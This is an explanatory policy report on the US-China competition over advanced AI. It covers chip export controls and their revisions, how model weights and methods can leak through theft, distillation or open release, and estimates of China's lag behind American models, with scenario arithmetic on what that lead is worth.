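# US-China Competition over AGI: Offensive and Defensive Strategies for Protecting Frontier AI Technology

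## What is being protected, and from whom

In the competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), the American and Chinese governments, and the companies under their jurisdiction, are trying to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies lead by months, according to most estimates. A rival can buy, steal, or copy much of what gives them that lead, or download it once its owner has published it. Since October 2022, successive American administrations have tried to slow these losses, mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips, and China has responded with restrictions of its own.

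### AGI and superintelligence

AGI means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and policy writers use the term loosely. *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, a column by Council on Foreign Relations president Michael Froman, describes AGI as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power. That is closer to what researchers call superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. Froman also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be obvious, because models become more sophisticated gradually. Lawmakers therefore have trouble writing a rule that takes effect when AGI arrives. The rules they do write apply to things officials can count or inspect, above all chips.

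"Superintelligence" has since gained an official US meaning that has little to do with the older one of machines that outthink people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of AI, so an "advanced SI chip" in a US regulation from late 2026 is an AI chip. China still uses "AI", and when the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

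### How a model comes into being, and how it can be lost

Alder, a hypothetical American laboratory, sets out to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time.

The laboratory begins with compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. It orders 35,000 specialised chips. An American company such as Nvidia designs them, a foundry in Taiwan makes them, and other firms package them and build them into servers. Chips can be diverted at any of these handovers. A Chinese laboratory can buy the same chips openly when American law allows it, or through a front company in a third country when it does not. It can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, so that no hardware enters China. In November 2026 the US government moved against such renting with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry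 and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

While the data centre is being built, Alder's researchers run small experiments to find out which data to keep, how to arrange the network and how to stop a long training run from failing halfway. What they learn are algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that let a laboratory train models better or more cheaply. Some fit on a page. An employee who leaves for a competitor remembers them, an intruder can copy them from internal documents, and a researcher can reveal one in conversation at a conference. The laboratory still has the insight afterwards, so it may never notice the leak.

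Then comes the training run. Suppose that Alder has a trillion weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and that it learns from 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb for models that use all their weights on every token puts the work at six operations per weight per token:

6 × 10¹² weights × (2 × 10¹³) tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years for this training run, while the laboratory's 35,000 chips need about 100 days. The run produces a file of weights that, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. These are round numbers for an invented model, but training a real frontier model also takes far more resources than copying its weights, so whoever steals them gets the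 result of the run without paying for it.

The laboratory now sells access to Alder. Customers send questions to its servers and receive answers but not the weights, so Alder is a closed model. A competitor can collect the answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The quality of the resulting imitation depends on what the competitor asked and which model it started from. The laboratory cannot fully prevent distillation without giving up the sales that pay for its next model.

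Alder could also reach China without any wrongdoing if the laboratory decides to publish the model's weights. Alder would then be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody could recall the copies.

A follower gains something different from each of these losses. Stolen or published weights give it one finished model, which loses its advantage as newer ones appear. To train a successor, the follower needs the methods, which stay useful for longer. In either case, it still needs chips to train the successor or to serve Alder to millions of users. Chip restrictions can therefore remain partly effective even after weights are stolen, though they do much less against a thief who wants to run a few copies for a narrow purpose, such as finding flaws in software.

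### The parties

American AI laboratories and chip makers have opposed interests in chip export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay on US chip policy, counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the forces behind the controls. Anthropic told the White House science office in March 2025 that stringent limits on chip exports to countries such as China were important. Its stated reasons are safety and national security, but it also gains when its Chinese competitors run short of chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, and it designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within the limits then in force.

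Within the US government, the Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or know-how go to certain countries or persons, but it does not always write the rules. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's coordinating body for security policy, wrote and directed the November 2026 rule. The intelligence agencies follow Chinese programmes and warn American companies about spies, and they would probably be largely responsible for any covert operation against a foreign AI system. Congress passes the laws that authorise the controls and questions the officials who apply them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) discusses the November rule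 alongside predictions of intense congressional oversight.

DeepSeek is the Chinese laboratory that most alarmed Washington. With its V3 and R1 models, released in late 2024 and early 2025, it showed that a Chinese company could build advanced models despite US export controls. Huawei is trying to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence openly pursue AGI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the use of AI in factories, and the Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, metals that chip and magnet makers need. American laboratories also have to defend against the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and the cyber units of the People's Liberation Army.

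Much policy depends on how independent these Chinese companies are of the Chinese state, which is disputed. The November 2026 rule covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whatever its business, and exempts only commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this breadth on the grounds that advanced models could aid military and intelligence work, from weapons design to cyber-espionage. The essay in The Cairo Review objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links, and that no Chinese military body would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. This objection has some weight against the claim that the army is renting chips abroad today, but less against the bureau's concern, because a civilian company can train a model on rented chips and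 bring the weights home, where the army can use them without sending any data abroad. China's 2017 intelligence law also obliges organisations to assist the security services.

### Offence and defence in a 2025 memo

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from January 2025, sorts the available tools into offence and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded the Washington think tank to argue for American leadership in technology. The memorandum is an advocate's proposal and had no official standing. Its stated goal is American "domination", and most of it concerns how to reach AGI first, through several government programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

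In the memo's short offensive part, the National Security Council would give the president ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" any AGI system that a rival had "weaponized" against the United States. The examples are platforms for biological weapons, autonomous systems for cyberattack, and autonomous propaganda aimed at American citizens. The condition is hostile use, which is narrower than in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a later deterrence proposal under which a rival's bid for dominance would itself be grounds for sabotage. But the memo doesn't define "weaponized", and the word is hard to define for general-purpose AI. A model that repairs a bank's software can also look for security holes in it, so an American president might have to decide whether a system counts as a weapon before anyone had used it as one.

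The authors list nine defensive items. They want the agencies that work against the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to take on AGI too, starting with a search for chokepoints, the inputs the United States controls. They also want strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data; mandatory cybersecurity standards; tighter research security in laboratories and universities; stronger enforcement against intellectual property theft; rules on protecting model weights; and international cooperation on security. They call for "a simple position" on open-source models but don't offer one, and they don't say how far the government should take over AGI development.

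The list has gaps when compared with the imagined Alder. It has no item on copying a model through its answers, which would fit best under intellectual property. Its item on export controls covers hardware designs but not finished chips, which were by then the core of American policy. The approach borrowed from arms control also fits some assets better than others. Advanced chips resemble the materials that inspectors already track because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Methods and weight files have neither property, and a rival needs only one undetected copy.

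Writers also draw the line between offence and defence in different places. The Cairo Review treats promoting American AI companies as the offensive half of American policy and trying to slow China down as the defensive half. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer buy chips has little reason to see the effort to slow China down as defensive.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them.
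- October 2023: the bureau changes the performance thresholds and adds more technologies.
- December 2024: the bureau extends the controls to further chipmaking tools and blacklists companies across China's chip supply chain.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- April 2025: the Trump administration bans sales of the H20 to China.
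- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: the administration tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales after all.
- October 2025: China's Ministry of Commerce claims jurisdiction over foreign products with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese heavy-rare-earth content, as Froman reports.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.
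- May 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: the two governments agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: the rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally ends the Diffusion Rule, including, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out, its export control on model weights.
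- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where, by the account of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.
- December 2026: the G20 summit in Miami is the expected setting for the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

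## How large the American lead is and what losing it would cost

The American lead in AI is the time China would need to match the capability of today's best American models. Researchers cannot measure this directly because China has not yet reached that level, so they estimate how long ago the US had a model as good as China's best one today. This lag equals the lead only if China improves from now on as fast as the US did over that period. Most estimates published in 2026 put the lag between three and nine months, although some analysts who compare scores instead of dates conclude that the gap has almost disappeared.

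### Lag on a capability index

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures a model's lag as how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the model scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind. The lag in months cannot be calculated from the gap in points, or vice versa.

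Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. It found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by about eight points.

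The two figures differ so much because frontier scores rise in jumps. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That puts it between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). The lag is five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro and eight and a half measured from GPT-5. The scores are also uncertain, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5.

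Epoch's four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models, and it approximates the gap between China and the United States only by coincidence. Epoch's data include closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The two gaps were close in spring 2026 because the open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above Alibaba's best closed model, but they can easily diverge. If Chinese companies keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests they have begun to do, the open-closed gap will grow even if China loses no ground. It will shrink if an American company releases a very strong open model, even if no Chinese laboratory has learned to train anything better.

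The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body for AI, compares the two countries directly. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like pupils and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scaled the ability scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. The closest American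 match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can choose which public benchmarks to report, and questions from those benchmarks can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside providers, who may serve them badly. CAISI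 avoided this by running DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's own scores.

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points this out and adds that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly steady gap, while CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them by outcome, but it may still have preferred the kinds of tests that American models do well on. Some of its later findings were favorable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched a six-month-old American model overall and an only four-month-old one on cyber tasks.

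### Lag on cyber tasks

An index averages a model's strengths and weaknesses, but a government worried about hackers mostly wants to know how well the model can hack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a novice with some technical background to those suited to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. It also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

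On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute's headline range of four to seven months comes from these results, and is down from six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than the range suggests, falling short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. The institute gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall there through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

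The gap had narrowed relative to the frontier of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had recorded, and neither Chinese model came near them. The next Chinese candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of the network attack on average in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit. The leading American models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on about 20, and Kimi K3 on none.

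Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months by October for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and the British institute use different tests, so their figures can't be compared to tell whether the lag grew over the summer, but they make it doubtful that the lag kept narrowing as it had in early 2026.

### Why the autumn estimates disagree

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind the best American one, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark, as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index had already declared the gap "effectively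 closed", with a difference of 2.7 per cent in March. Seven weeks after the Bloomberg figure, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months.

A small percentage gap can mean a long lag, because near the top of a test only the hardest questions still separate the models, and the leader's extra ability adds few points. CAISI's mathematics results are an example. Rankings also depend on the date of the comparison. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index just after its release in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American releases. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests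 shortly before the November scores, and Chinese models did badly on some of the new tests. The nine months are a forecast of what tighter chip rules and better defences against copying might do.

Most of the dated measurements are consistent with Chinese models lagging American ones by four to eight months. The longer estimates come mainly from unpublished tests and long tasks. All of these measurements compare models that testers could access, so the true lead could be larger or smaller depending on what laboratories in either country have built but not yet shown to anyone.

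### The gap in compute

The United States is much further ahead in chips than in models. Anthropic, which wants tighter US restrictions, cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei's chips provide 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened them. The Huawei comparison covers only what the two companies make, so the Chinese side excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented, and the American side excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

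The large gap in chips has produced a lag of only months, partly because a follower can manage with less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. xAI used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels both American figures speculative, but even if they were off by a factor of two or three, Moonshot would still have used far less compute per point.

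Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones by evading the chip controls and training on the outputs of American models. It argues that compute will matter more in future, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and then use its models to find more. Benchmarks also don't measure how many customers a company can serve, which a shortage of chips limits.

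### A four-month lead in numbers

Suppose that the best American model gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, which is close to the recent pace, and that China follows four months behind at the same speed. The lead is then

14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points.

Epoch measured eight points because real progress is less even than this. The smooth version is still useful for seeing how different events would change the lead.

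If a Chinese laboratory stole the weights of the best American model, the gap would close that day. The American frontier would then pull ahead of the stolen model by 1.2 points a month. The laboratory's own research, starting 4.7 points lower, would take four months to produce a model as good as the stolen one, and by then the American lead would be back to four months. The theft would have halved the average gap over this period but had no lasting effect, unless the laboratory used the stolen model to speed up its own research or stole the next one. If it also stole the methods and had enough chips to use them, it could continue from the frontier, and the lead might not return.

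A chip shortage would slow the improvement of China's models but wouldn't change how far behind they are at the start. If a shortage holds China to ten points a year, the gap would grow by four points a year. After one year it would be 8.7 points, and China's best model would match an American one from 7.4 months earlier.

When AI systems start to speed up AI research, the effect on the American lead depends on who benefits and when. Suppose that models above a certain level double the pace of progress to 28 points a year, and that American laboratories reach this level four months before Chinese ones. The gap grows from 4.7 to 9.3 points during those four months and then stays there, although the lag is still four months. If only the American laboratories can use the speedup, for instance because it requires very large numbers of chips, the gap reaches 18.7 points within a year.

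| What happens | Gap after one year (index points) | Lag after one year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep their pace | 4.7 | 4 |
| China steals the weights once | 4.7 (0 on the day of the theft) | 4 |
| China steals weights and methods and has the chips to use them | 0 | 0 |
| A chip shortage slows China to 10 points a year | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| AI doubles the pace in both countries, four months later in China | 9.3 | 4 |
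| AI doubles the pace in the United States only | 18.7 | 8 |

### The case for a decisive advantage

The value of a lead this size depends on what the leader can do with it. On the most dramatic view, the first country to reach AGI wins everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. The argument is that an AI able to do AI research would help build a better one, which would help build the next, and progress would speed up. Even if the follower were only months behind, the leader would make years of progress in that time. It would turn that capability into weapons, cyber operations or wealth, and use them to permanently stop the follower from catching up.

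The size of the American lead depends heavily on how much AI progress speeds up. If the pace doubled, a four-month lead would equal 9.3 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and not enough to conquer a nuclear power. At ten times the present pace, the same four months would equal 47 points, compared with 32 points between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5. A state that far ahead might find weaknesses in its rival's defences that the rival could not look for. No published measurement shows or rules out a tenfold acceleration.

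Even if AI progress does explode, the leading country may not be able to turn its AI capability into power. Software can spread within weeks, but factories, missiles and submarines take years to build. To prevail over China, the leader would also need a way to disable China's nuclear weapons or defend against them, and it would have to trust an untested system to do it. Beijing might also act before the leader was ready.

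A lead of a few months already has a more modest benefit that is easier to document, which is that it gives defenders time to fix security holes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before anyone else could use it. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. The British institute likewise describes the lag on cyber tasks as a window in which defenders can prepare before attackers have equivalent tools. This advantage is temporary. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have searched American infrastructure for holes while the defenders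 had nothing comparable.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects a continuing contest between the United States and China rather than a decisive victory, and it objects to the word "race" because the word implies a finish line. It expects the two countries to compete over the quality of their models, the use of those models at home, their spread abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval. It wants the United States to be far ahead by 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming the economy.

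In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models. The American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months, so an advance made in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, network defenders gain on attackers, and Washington can press Beijing to cooperate on safety from a position of strength. Anthropic adds that a comfortable lead would give laboratories time to test models that a close contest would push them to release too early.

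In the scenario Anthropic fears, the United States is still ahead, and Chinese models trail by a few months, about as far as they did in 2026. China gains because it puts slightly weaker models to use faster in its economy and army, and because Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and "good enough" models across poorer countries. So by Anthropic's own account, the United States could keep its present lead in models and still lose much of the benefit expected from it.

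The hopeful scenario would require Chinese progress to slow considerably. If the American lead starts at four months in 2026 and American progress continues at 14 points a year, the lead reaches 12 months in two years only if Chinese progress falls to 9.3 points a year, a third below the American pace. For a 24-month lead, it would have to fall to 2.3 points a year, close to a standstill. Starting from CAISI's figure of eight months, Chinese progress would have to fall to 11.7 points a year for a 12-month lead and 4.7 for a 24-month lead. A 24-month lead is therefore hard to reach unless American progress also accelerates and China can't follow. A first hint that tighter controls do slow Chinese laboratories came in November 2026, when Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it could no longer rent enough advanced chips. Tom's Hardware relayed the report eight days after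 the rule on remote access took effect, far too early to see the rule's own effect on the models.

Anthropic's commercial stake in chip controls is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't settle whether the argument about compute is right.

### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how a state would turn it into power, a question the decisive-advantage argument passes over quickly. The paper argues that AGI does not give a state power automatically. The AGI must be able to do particular valuable tasks, and do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS expects that this will sometimes prove unworkable.

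CNAS names five mechanisms by which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and later political effects. The first three mostly favour whoever has AGI. A loss of control, however, could first harm the country that built the system, and mass unemployment or unrest could weaken a government that had won the technical contest. CNAS therefore advises Washington to soften the effects of AGI on American society. Anthropic also lists political stability among its four areas of competition, but leaves it out of its scenarios.

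The value of a four-month lead depends on how a state intends to use it. Turning the lead into economic growth may take a long time. Suppose that an AGI designs a better battery in an afternoon. The country that owns the AGI still has to find the minerals, build the plant and train the workers. If the design leaks, a rival with more factories may be able to produce the battery sooner, and China's industrial strength makes this a serious possibility. Cyber operations need the least time because the product is software, so Anthropic's claim that a regime could field new capabilities within weeks is most plausible there.

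CNAS also divides the pursuit of AGI into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing it; in the second, one is about to reach it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. If the follower trailed by four months and kept its pace, the third phase would last four months. CNAS and Froman both point out that governments may not notice when that phase begins. A president could therefore believe that the rival was about to reach AGI when it was a year away, or the reverse. This makes the second phase look especially dangerous, and CNAS wants Washington to rehearse deciding whether and when to intervene, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

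CNAS calls its method informed speculation, and its doubts about how readily a lead converts into advantage are no better tested than Anthropic's confidence. Despite their different tones, both want to keep American resources and technology out of China's AI programmes. They differ on how much arriving first matters. A government might accept severe risks to keep a lead of a few months if those months could be decisive, but it has less reason to if the benefits come slowly and depend on industry, allies and public consent.

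### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

The race argument also assumes that China is racing to build AGI. CNAS examined this assumption through four competing interpretations of Chinese policy and found a "messy" mixture in which each is partly right. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it may never do so.

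Some Chinese organisations do aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said it is his company's goal, and the two Beijing institutes with AGI programmes have official support. Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI, and notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

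The Chinese government's best-known AI policy focuses on adoption. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets penetration targets for smart devices and AI agents of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials can meet these targets with year-old models. Beijing also prioritises "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed private investment in China, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today. Z.ai, one of China's leading laboratories, had revenue of $105 million that year. Bloomberg Intelligence describes a Chinese market of more than 1,100 language models in a price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. This suggests that China's government does not expect AGI to decide the future of the world, since it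 would otherwise probably have picked a few laboratories and given them most of the country's chips. But these statistics omit much of China's public funding, and a secret programme would not be visible from outside, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The United States could also lose leverage over other countries, according to the Chinese introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of another CNAS report. The introduction treats American control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, and argues that cheap Chinese models threaten Washington because they help other countries escape that control. The report itself puts China 3 to 12 months behind and finds Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. A buyer who needs a customer-service agent may not care about that gap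 in capability, so if Beijing mainly wants such customers, it can get much of what it wants without catching up.

If DeepSeek or Moonshot developed AGI first on its own initiative, Beijing could use it even if the government had never planned to pursue AGI. American officials therefore have to watch what Chinese laboratories can do as well as what Chinese leaders intend.

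## Export controls on AI chips

The US government can restrict chips more easily than any other part of the American lead in AI. But it has changed its chip controls almost every year since 2022, partly because Chinese companies found legal ways around them and partly because successive administrations disagreed about how much China should be allowed to buy.

### How a control works

Export controls rarely ban chip sales completely. Which sales go ahead depends largely on the licensing policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses a license unless the applicant justifies an exception. Under case-by-case review, it checks each sale against a set of conditions. An administration can therefore open the Chinese market to a chip by relaxing this policy, even if the chip stays on the control list.

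Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP = 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

The H200 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same. Since October 2023, exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China has required a licence. Some weaker chips also need one if they deliver high performance for their silicon area, because a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368, falls just below these limits.

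The bureau uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia. The rule applies US law to foreign-made items produced with American technology or in a plant that depends on American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced AI chips applies worldwide, and the bureau kept it when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

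The bureau also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for goods other companies can buy freely. Huawei has been on it since May 2019, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, since December 2020. Companies on the list can still receive large amounts of American goods. Huawei's suppliers obtained licences worth $61 billion in six months, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, Up News Info's copy of a 2021 Reuters report. Most were for goods that would not otherwise have needed a licence.

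The October 2022 controls covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, because China could otherwise buy the tools and make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls a year later. The bureau decides which factories to restrict based on what they make. The criteria that applied from December 2024 include processors made with 16/14-nanometre or finer technology, and flash memory with 128 or more layers (Holland & Knight, 2024). The December 2024 rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at high speed. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, these rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

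### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that had high processing power and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept their processing power, and sold them legally in China. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security removed connection speed as a criterion, which brought both chips under control, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought.

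The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips almost without limit, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have stayed shut out. Middle-tier countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H200s. Small orders would not have counted towards the cap, and approved data-centre operators could have obtained separate allowances. The caps would have made it harder for Chinese companies to get restricted chips through third countries, but they would also have limited how much computing power friendly countries could have. Industry and US partners protested, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

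By then the administration was tightening the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to export Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China. The government said it was concerned that the H20 could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement was supposed to last "for the indefinite future", but three months later the administration promised to license H20 sales.

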